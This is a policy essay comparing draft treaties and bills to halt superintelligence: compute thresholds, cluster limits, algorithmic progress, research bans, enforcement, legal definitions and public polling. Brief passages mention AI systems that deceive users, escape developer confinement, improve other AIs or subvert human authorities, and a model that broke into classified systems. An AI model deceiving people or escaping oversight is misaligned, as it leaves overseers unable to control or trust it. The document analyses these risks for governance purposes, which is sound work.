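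For a run in the monitored band, the developer must submit its code and a FLOP estimate, and give supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must each approve the run in writing. The code may use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying. It may also grant exemptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

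### Counting FLOP

A chip can do arithmetic with 32, 16 or 8 bits per number. Using fewer bits makes the chip faster but the results less exact. An H100, for example, is twice as fast in the 8-bit format (FP8) as in the 16-bit format (FP16). If the treaty converted everything into 16-bit equivalents, a developer could halve its declared total by switching to FP8. The drafters therefore count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

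They also define a training run broadly, as any process that adjusts a model's parameters. The definition explicitly includes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets a reward for doing well. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts rather than adjusting the parameters. The phrase "any computational process" seems to cover both, but a developer close to the limit would have a motive to argue otherwise, so it would help if the drafters clarified this.

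### Who may change the numbers

The technical body proposes changes to the training limits and the cluster size. Above it is an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, and either country can veto a change. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, can make a change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

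One government can therefore keep the old compute limit in place. This favours whoever wants a looser limit, because developers can train a better model each year with the same number of FLOP, although the same rule would be cautious in most treaties.

### From FLOP to days

Together, the limits on clusters and on training determine how long somebody would need to break the rules on chips that nobody monitors. At FP8 and half of full speed, the formula from the first section becomes

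seconds = FLOP in the run ÷ (number of H100s × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5)

which gives these times:

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring starts) | 7.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | 73 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) | 2 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 117 days |

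Each run would take twice as long in FP16. Chips that can train in a 4-bit format would roughly halve the original times, because the draft rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the number of bits in the format.

The first column shows why the drafters chose 16 chips. An owner of that many would need a week to reach the monitored band, which is long enough that a hobbyist would not do it by accident, and two years to reach the ban. Scher and colleagues call two years of continuous running only "somewhat impractical". The post-training ban is much less secure, because an unmonitored cluster of legal size could break it in ten weeks by starting from a powerful model that anyone can download. That may be the quickest way to a dangerous system under the agreement.

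Somebody could also link several small clusters. Ten of them, together containing about $5 million worth of chips at 2025 prices, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if linking them did not slow the training. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on one job. This definition covers linked clusters, but outsiders cannot see whether distant machines are sharing a job, so the draft relies on a separate ban on research into training across many sites.

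A large data centre poses the opposite problem. With 100,000 chips, it could exceed the banned level of compute in under three hours. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, so a team that set out after an alarm would arrive too late to prevent this. Continuous on-site monitoring is therefore essential. Exceeding the limit would not itself be catastrophic, however, and the same data centre would need 12 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and nearly four months to reach 10²⁷. The low limit leaves days or months of warning if danger begins only at those scales, but less than six hours if it begins at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

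### Three other plans

A precursor to the MIRI limits came from the AI company Conjecture, where Andrea Miotti then worked. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" at 10²⁴ FLOP and a "Danger Threshold" at 10²¹ FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and predictions of dangerous abilities.

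*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same numerical limits as the MIRI agreement but proposes different institutions. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap on training compute a thousand times higher and adds a limit on how fast a finished system may run.

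| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Post-training ban | No separate limit | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | Counts towards the total |
| Oversight starts | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second |
| Limit on hardware or speed | None; states report large concentrations of chips | 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites | 16 H100-equivalents outside declared sites | 10²⁰ FLOP a second for a running system |
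| Unit | 32-bit operations | 16-bit equivalent or raw count, whichever is higher | 16-bit equivalent or raw count, whichever is higher | All computation that could have affected the output |
| Who changes the numbers | Yearly conference, later an agency | Director-General for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | Director-General for 30 days, then the United States and China together | An international agency |

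Aguirre can set a high cap because he intends it only to prevent runaway superintelligence. Keep the Future Human concedes that the cap "might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems". For those he relies on licensing and on strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The burden would fall on a few large companies. His cap of 10²⁷ FLOP also exceeded the compute used to train any system that existed when he wrote, so no company would have had to give up a finished model.

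The MIRI draft and the If Anyone Builds It treaty set low limits on the view that a limit that is too high could mean human extinction. They aim to stop development before anyone trains an AI that could automate AI research, and accept that the limits will catch a great deal of harmless work. Sixteen H100-equivalents is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, according to MIRI, and every supercomputer counts as a covered cluster, even one used for weather forecasting. The owner of a harmless cluster would have to accept continuous on-site monitoring, might have to move the chips to a larger data centre, and would have to switch them off if inspectors could not verify their use. These are heavy burdens to impose because of a false alarm, though milder than sabotage. Some of the drafters' colleagues favour a lower limit. A note to the If Anyone Builds It treaty says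 that 16 is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe, and the MIRI draft allows for a later cut to eight.

Miotti fears misuse and human-level AI as well as loss of control and superintelligence, so oversight begins at 10²¹ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day. The moratorium also covers possession and use, so under a literal reading anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 would be breaking it. The definition of FLOP, however, loosens the limits because it mentions only 32-bit operations. Developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, which a literal reading would exclude entirely. Counting two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation would be more sensible but would still double the allowance.

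The two drafts have matching numbers but different rules for voting and approval. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the 15 council members could tighten the limits over American or Chinese objections. That makes tightening easier, but the two leading AI powers may refuse to sign a treaty with such a rule. A training run would also count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. Under the MIRI agreement, no training run in the monitored band could start until inspectors from both countries had signed off.

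The *Appendixes* to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* give the most thorough method of counting compute. They define a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result could have changed what the model produces. An accountant would trace the graph back through fine-tuning and data preparation, stopping where a person had made a significant change. Discarded attempts do not count.

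When a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation, Aguirre's rule adds the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total. The MIRI definitions count only the run itself, so a developer could use just under 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model on the outputs of an old one that had used 10²⁶, and the old model's compute would not count. The definitions also don't specify whether to add up the compute from several post-training runs on one model. Inspectors could refuse such projects in the monitored band, but that would require the judgement that a numerical limit is supposed to make unnecessary. A practical drawback of Aguirre's method is that someone has to reconstruct the history of every model and data set involved.

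### A limit that loosens by itself

Draft treaties use training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. The drafters would rather limit capability directly, but unlike compute, it isn't known before training.

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because models need fewer operations to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit after *t* years is as capable as one that would have needed 3ᵗ times as much computation at the start. After 2.1 years, the strictest plan's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would permit models as capable as those that initially took 10²⁵ FLOP. After 6.3 years, it would permit the equivalent of 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the initial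 limit in Aguirre's plan.

Algorithmic progress has already loosened the limits in the drafts. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP based on the algorithms of mid-2025. When the conference version came out a year later, the same limit allowed about three times as much capability. Miotti had chosen the same figure roughly two years before Scher and colleagues, when it allowed about a ninth as much capability as in mid-2025.

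The same trend weakens limits on chip clusters. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do the work of 16 today. An H100 has between three and ten times the capacity of most consumer computers, so an ordinary home computer could match those 16 chips after roughly three and a half to four and a half years, if memory were not a constraint. The drafters recognize that a treaty relying on FLOP alone would end with governments monitoring home computers. They doubt that this could be done and think it would be wrong to try.

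Recent evidence mostly supports a rate close to theirs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) compares four estimates. The estimate for language models, based on 231 systems from 2012 to 2023, is that the necessary computation halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. For image recognition, it halves every 9 months, or falls by a factor of 2.5 a year. Aguirre also cites that figure, and admits that if it held for the most capable systems, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long".

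The estimate for language models is uncertain, though, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The limit could therefore become ten times looser in anywhere from 15 months to four years, and a government could not safely plan on the middle of that range.

Falling prices are poor evidence that the limits are failing hundreds of times faster than the drafters assume. The price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, but these figures also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and the use of distillation to make models cheap to run. After adjusting for hardware, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that the contribution of better algorithms is close to the rate for training. However, the data on language models stop in 2023, and an AI that could do much of the research itself might speed up the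 trend.

### Sudden jumps

Progress can also be less even than an average rate suggests. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, according to Ho and colleagues. At an average rate of three times a year, that much progress would take nearly two years. If progress were steady, governments would see plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable, as Scher and colleagues point out, but they might see hardly any before a jump.

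*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the jumps matter even more. The researchers trained models with and without particular innovations and found that the gains depend on scale. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain the paper attributes to hardware. At the scale of 2023's models, the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A change in how developers divide computation between model size and the amount of data explains most of the rest.

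The same paper discusses an earlier estimate that the total gain over the decade was 22,000-fold. On that estimate, a 72 per cent share would make the transformer's contribution about 1,300-fold, rather than 7.2-fold. The two calculations define the gain differently, and the larger figure applies only to large training runs, but the difference shows how little anyone could have said in advance about the transformer's effect on a treaty.

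If the best new methods pay off only in large runs, a low cap on training compute denies developers part of the benefit. It also makes the methods harder to find, because small experiments may show nothing remarkable. But a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is not low in this sense, since it is 100 million times the size of the runs where progress looked slow.

Human learning gives another reason to doubt that a 10²⁴ FLOP threshold will stay safe. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the ban begins. The estimate is rough, and nobody knows how to train a machine as efficiently as a brain. But it suggests that human-level learning is physically possible with that much computation, and Forethought thinks more efficient learners than the brain could exist.

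### More from a model after training

A developer can also improve a model's results without a larger training run. OpenAI's o-series models use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. This computation is inference, which does not change the model's parameters, so it does not count toward the total that the MIRI draft limits. Scher and colleagues mention these models as an early sign that their approach may be losing effectiveness.

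Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can reduce inference compute by about a factor of ten. By that estimate, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP of training might match a model trained with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP by using ten times as much compute on each answer. The trade-off does not hold indefinitely, and the extra inference is expensive for a company with millions of customers, but it might be acceptable to a secret project with only one.

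Reinforcement learning is less of a gap because the draft counts the compute it uses. The danger is that it becomes more efficient. If a little post-training could produce large gains, developers could make downloadable models much more capable, and the limit of 10²³ FLOP would then matter most.

Aguirre's is the only one of these proposals with a numerical limit on inference. His cap of 10²⁰ FLOP a second corresponds, by his rough conversion, to about 100,000 H100s working on one system. He defines a system to include networks connected to one another, so a fleet of AI researchers that read each other's results, like the one in the MAIM papers, would arguably count as a single system. That makes the cap one of the few numerical limits that bear directly on an intelligence recursion. The cap is loose, since 100,000 chips could run a large fleet. Aguirre's training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be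 easier to defend if it stayed the same and the inference cap were lowered.

### Can the numbers keep up?

All four texts provide for lowering the limits later. Miotti's draft states that dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources over time, and it has the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues let the technical body test models from the monitored band, partly to learn whether algorithms are improving despite the treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes two measurements suited to this. One identifies later models that match earlier leading models with less computation. The other tracks how capability has risen over time for a fixed amount of training computation, which a body enforcing a fixed limit needs to know.

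Yearly reviews would be frequent enough to keep up with the average trend in algorithmic efficiency. An emergency change lasts 30 days, and in that time a threefold yearly gain loosens a limit by only about 9 per cent. The emergency power is better suited to a sudden jump in efficiency, but the Director-General would have to hear of it, and a company that had discovered an advance comparable to the transformer would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret.

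Lowering the training compute limit would work only for a while. If algorithms improve at the rate the drafters use, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP in five years to hold capability constant. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach that lower limit in three days. The coalition would therefore also have to reduce the permitted cluster size, and the drafters already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find.

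Their main reply is therefore to slow the decay by restricting research on better algorithms. They also argue for acting soon, because the technical situation could deteriorate with delay. They believe the agreement would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but they do not claim it would still work if a different way of building AI needed far fewer chips.

A research ban would have to be remarkably effective to keep the compute limits adequate throughout the planned halt, which may last decades. If the ban removed two-thirds of algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the remaining third would still improve efficiency by a factor of 1.44 a year, or about 1,500 over 20 years. A training run at the legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have more effective compute than a run at Aguirre's cap had at the start of the halt.

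## Bans on research and capabilities in draft treaties, and what sets off enforcement

The compute limits in the MIRI draft depend on the research restrictions in Article VIII, which cover research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. The article lists four kinds: better methods of training general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered sites or evading the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. A division of the coalition's technical body classifies this research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the division. They must stop banned research, and nobody may fund, teach or publish it.

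The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* restricts any improvement in training methods that would make models more capable or more efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to improvements that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. They also exempted work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities.

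The narrower wording would spare many researchers, but it is harder to apply in advance. Researchers usually know whether an idea is meant to improve a model, but they often can't tell whether the improvement will be dramatic until someone tries it at scale. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on machine translation, and under the MIRI draft they could have argued in good faith that they were working on a single application.

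Under the draft treaty, the research division would interpret the categories of banned research, answer questions about them and revise their boundaries as the field changes, so in practice its latest ruling would determine what triggers enforcement. An honest researcher could get a clear enough answer by asking before starting work. A foreign government would know what the coalition had banned but would still have to find out who was doing it.

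Article VIII also has a gap for AI improvements that need no further training. In their commentary, the drafters say the ban should cover inference algorithms, and they worry that a new prompting method could make an old model much better. But the first category on the list mentions only training methods. The general wording about advancing towards ASI might cover other methods, but listing them would be safer.

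### Approved techniques and worrying capabilities

Inspectors have an easier task with training runs in the monitored band, because they check whether every technique in the code is on the technical body's whitelist. Using an unlisted technique is a breach, whatever its effect. Scher and colleagues would also treat a novel method as evidence that somebody had done restricted research, so inspectors could discover such research without observing it directly.

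Lists of permitted things are generally harder to evade than lists of forbidden ones. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 to 2004 identified guns by model or by particular features, and manufacturers responded with versions that lacked those features. A developer cannot evade the whitelist by changing a detail of a method, because the changed method would not be on it either. However, harmless new methods also have to wait for approval. The whitelist also does not apply below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could test a new method in many small runs, restricted only by Article VIII.

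The technical body may also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define these, but the commentary on a later article gives some idea of what might count. It mentions tests for dangerous abilities in specific fields and checks for training data meant to teach a model to automate AI research. This trigger is tied more directly to the danger than any other in the draft, and it can take effect before training is complete.

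The voting rules weaken it. Either country's inspectors can prevent a run from starting, but each member of the Executive Council can veto any decision of the technical body, which seems to include an order to pause. A single government could therefore block a pause once a run is under way, and the government whose company is training the model has the most reason to do so. Requiring both countries to renew their approval during the run would remove this problem.

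Governments already react to worrying capabilities, though they have done so after training. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. According to Miotti's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), the Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of models before deployment. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using it, and the company disabled both models. The MIRI draft would have let inspectors test partly trained copies months earlier.

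### How the draft replaces proof of intent

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could destroy humanity, but an inspector cannot safely test for that ability. Proving that a developer is aiming to build such a system is hardly easier, because a company may say, and believe, that it is building a coding assistant.

Under Article II, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if the technical body has not explicitly authorised it and it violates the limits in Article IV, which covers training. Suppose a company trains a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and tells nobody. An inspector has to establish the size of the run and that it was not authorised, both of which are matters of record. The company's plans are irrelevant, as is the model's inability to do anything but translate. The clause gives the company no way to rebut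 the presumption.

This is less harsh for developers in member states, who can ask for an exemption before they start. Developers elsewhere cannot, because Article I allows only members to carry out AI work that requires supervision. Every large training run outside the coalition is therefore presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence.

The presumption that a violator is seeking superintelligence applies only to breaches of the training limits. Somebody who hides 50 H100s in a warehouse violates the rules on chips but is not presumed to have that aim. Because the use of force requires evidence of the aim, a government that found the warehouse but no training run would need other evidence of what the chips were for. Extending the presumption to undeclared clusters would give more warning, but it would also cover a university that had forgotten to register its machines.

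It would also help if the draft defined exactly which "limits" it covers. The compute thresholds clearly count, but Article IV also contains the whitelist and the duty to report monitored runs. A paperwork mistake should not carry the same presumption as a secret run a hundred times larger.

### From suspicion to force

Three articles govern what happens when a government suspects a violation.

| | Challenge inspection (Article X) | Dispute resolution (Article XI) | Protective Action (Article XII) |
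|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | A concern, to open a dispute; a violation, for penalties | Credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to |
| Who decides | The Executive Council | Any member can open a dispute; the council rules on it | The state that acts |
| American and Chinese vetoes | Either country can block the inspection | Either can block the ruling | None beforehand; either can block a later finding of misuse |
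| Non-members | The council can ask them for information, but they have no duty to admit inspectors | Not covered | Possible targets |

Once the council approves a challenge inspection, the host country has 24 hours to let the team in. During that time officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the country that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

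The MIRI draft bases its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires every council member to agree, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site and the United States an inspection of an American one. This veto matters little at declared data centres, which are monitored continuously, but challenge inspections are mostly for undeclared ones. Under the book's treaty, a majority of the 15-member council can approve an inspection, and no member has a veto.

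A dispute begins when a member that suspects another of a violation notifies it. The accused country must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can investigate or order an inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The accused country can block the finding if it sits on the council.

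Even if the council decided immediately, the procedure would take six days, five for an explanation and one for access. In that time 100,000 H100s, at the speed assumed in the previous section's table, could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 50 times the banned amount. The procedure is therefore too slow for a cluster of that size, though a satellite would probably have spotted it. It is quick enough for a secret cluster of 1,000, which is harder to find but would get only halfway to the banned amount in six days. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before using force, and they concede that five days may be too long.

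Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies they must come after milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and the other members agree not to retaliate.

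This improves on the MAIM papers because a developer can read in advance what would justify an attack and what steps should come before one. But the vetoes are misplaced, because an inspection requires consent from both Washington and Beijing, even though an airstrike can go ahead without it. A government that cannot get its inspection approved may conclude that it can only wait or attack.

"Credible evidence" is also undefined, and the acting state need not show its evidence to anyone beforehand or include it in the public statement. The council reviews each action afterwards, but if the United States or China had carried out the strike, it could veto a finding against itself. Excluding the acting state from that vote would be an easy fix, although both countries might then hesitate to sign.

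The drafters reply that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself. They point to the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, which took place without any AI agreement. They argue that writing the rules down makes the deterrent clearer and lets them add safeguards. This argument is persuasive as applied to members, since they would have consented to the rules.

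MIRI's draft treaty makes a less persuasive case for enforcement against countries that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or chip-making equipment, and would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop them from developing superintelligence. MIRI notes that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves. A country that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters, and it remains a possible target. The draft bases all these measures on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many international lawyers doubt that it permits force before any attack, and a strike on a training run would be an unusually early use of force. Members can agree not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but they cannot waive the rights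 of a country outside the treaty.

Yudkowsky made a blunter proposal in a March 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He wanted a worldwide halt to large training runs. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of GPUs (the usual kind of AI chip), he wrote, other countries should be willing to destroy the data centre by airstrike. His trigger, building the cluster, comes earlier than any in Article XII and is fairly easy to see for a large site. It applies whatever the cluster is for, whereas the MIRI draft requires evidence of the aim and puts sanctions first where time allows. For a non-member, the difference shrinks once training starts, because the draft then presumes the aim.

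### A Narrow Path and ControlAI's proposals

Miotti, who wrote the 2023 compute treaty, now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In 2024 he, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport published *A Narrow Path*, a plan whose first phase would prevent superintelligence from being built for 20 years. The plan would also ban some AIs short of superintelligence: those that improve other AIs, those that can break out of the environment their developers confine them to, and those whose behaviour nobody can bound in advance. A regulator would license large training runs and large computing facilities, again using computation as a proxy for general intelligence.

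The ban on AIs improving AIs resembles the red line on intelligence recursion in the MAIM papers, but it does not require the research to be fully autonomous, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping one person in the loop. Deciding what counts as improvement is difficult. Scher and colleagues note that by 2025 some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. Some of that code goes into the next model. *A Narrow Path* applies the ban to programs produced by training rather than written by hand, which exempts ordinary software but would still cover everyday practice at an AI company.

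A different problem with banning AIs that can break out is that developers usually discover an ability by testing a model that already has it. The licence is the part of the plan that can stop developers from building such a model.

Miotti's June 2026 essay in Persuasion is much less specific. It proposes a group of countries that would each prevent the development of superintelligence at home, under a "trust but verify" regime. If anyone outside the group "tries to develop it", members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti doesn't mention military action, and he doesn't say what would count as trying, which a treaty would need to define. A mistaken finding would be less dangerous with these responses than with military ones, but a determined state could outlast them, as North Korea did after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

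Members of the Canadian parliament have endorsed the same "trust but verify" approach, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. In Britain, ControlAI has drafted a law.

### Definitions in the bills

Legislators cannot easily borrow the MIRI definition, because a criminal court would have to apply it. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence without comparing machines with people. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the bill's definition as a system that can seriously damage British security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The bill would also monitor and restrict precursors, create criminal offences and oblige the government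 to seek a global ban.

This wording focuses on loss of control, which is what the sponsors fear, but it could also cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A prosecutor could argue that such a model is capable of circumventing the authorities, even if it is mediocre at everything except hacking.

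An earlier amendment that Sobel supported has a stricter test. As ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it, a superintelligent system is one that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Because the conditions are joined by "and", a system would have to meet all three.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any AI that meets either of two definitions. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is close to MIRI's definition but replaces destruction with disempowerment, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

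The first definition covers systems at human level, well below what most people mean by superintelligence. It does not say how broad the range of tasks has to be, and a model that equals people at programming, mathematics and translation might already qualify. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to their users, so the deception criterion, read literally, would prohibit products already on sale. Violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, so developers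 would want to know exactly what the bill prohibits.

Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines "dangerous" systems most broadly, including human-level AI, superintelligence and any AI that poses severe risks to global or national security. Compared with a FLOP limit, all four texts more directly describe what their sponsors fear. But their definitions would trigger enforcement late, because a court or an inspector can apply them with confidence only to a finished system.

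Neither bill is likely to become law soon, because private members' bills rarely pass in Britain and the American bill faces a Republican Congress. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government is exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

### Objections to banning research

The British government is hesitant partly because the term "superintelligence" is vague. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it. The MIRI draft handles this better than the bills do, because its compute limits and whitelist don't depend on an agreed definition. The objection still applies to Article VIII. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, while tens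 of millions of people may know the basics of the field. A vaguer ban would leave more of those people unsure whether it applies to them.

A second complaint is that such bans are illiberal. Governments would track where certain scientists work, interview them and punish them for publishing. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, and the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Their best chance to do so came in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing the design principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

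Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but say they see no other way to prevent superintelligence. They answer the wider charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. As safeguards, they suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. The comparison with the present course will convince only people who already expect superintelligence, because others will see new surveillance powers with nothing gained in return. Another difficulty is that the Chinese Communist Party runs one of the two governments with a veto.

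Yann LeCun is the best-known critic who thinks the whole discussion is premature. In October 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he told the Financial Times that debating existential risk made little sense until someone could design a system that learns as well as a cat, and that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive. But a model can evidently break into classified networks without learning like a cat, so the comparison has become a poor guide to danger. It also does not address the drafters' point that dangerous abilities arrive unpredictably.

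LeCun's stronger argument is that scaling up today's language models will not produce human-level intelligence and that a different design will be necessary. If he is right, the FLOP limits apply to the wrong systems. That would be a poor reason to drop the research ban, however, because the dangerous step would then be inventing the new design. The book's version of Article VIII, which restricts kinds of AI beyond machine learning, comes closest to covering that case, and some of LeCun's own research might fall under it.

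## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and the conditions for lifting a ban

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, sets out a ban in one sentence, while the MIRI draft takes a dozen or more articles. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and under control, and "strong public buy-in". It sets no threshold below superintelligence itself, whether in FLOP, chips, research methods or capabilities, and no penalty for anyone who goes ahead.

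A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the launch announcement as it now stands on the institute's website, has a looser definition: AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The difference hardly matters in a petition, but it would in court, where a system that beat everyone at programming, law and medicine but could not run a business might meet the second definition and not the first.

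The signatories are unusually varied, and include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed alongside the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Five Nobel laureates, several religious leaders and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. The number of signatories passed 50,000 early on, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and stood at 71,390 in late July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

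### The poll, and how much buy-in is available

The institute released a poll with the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that conducted the poll, describes the method and results. The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a definition of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI. They also read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

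Bryson Gillette classed 64 per cent of respondents as "not bought in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks that figure down into 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous and 16 per cent were bought in.

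The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo at 5 per cent, counting only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But other respondents would leave development to normal business processes, which an AI executive could fairly call the status quo. If they are included, support is nearer 16 per cent, still a small minority.

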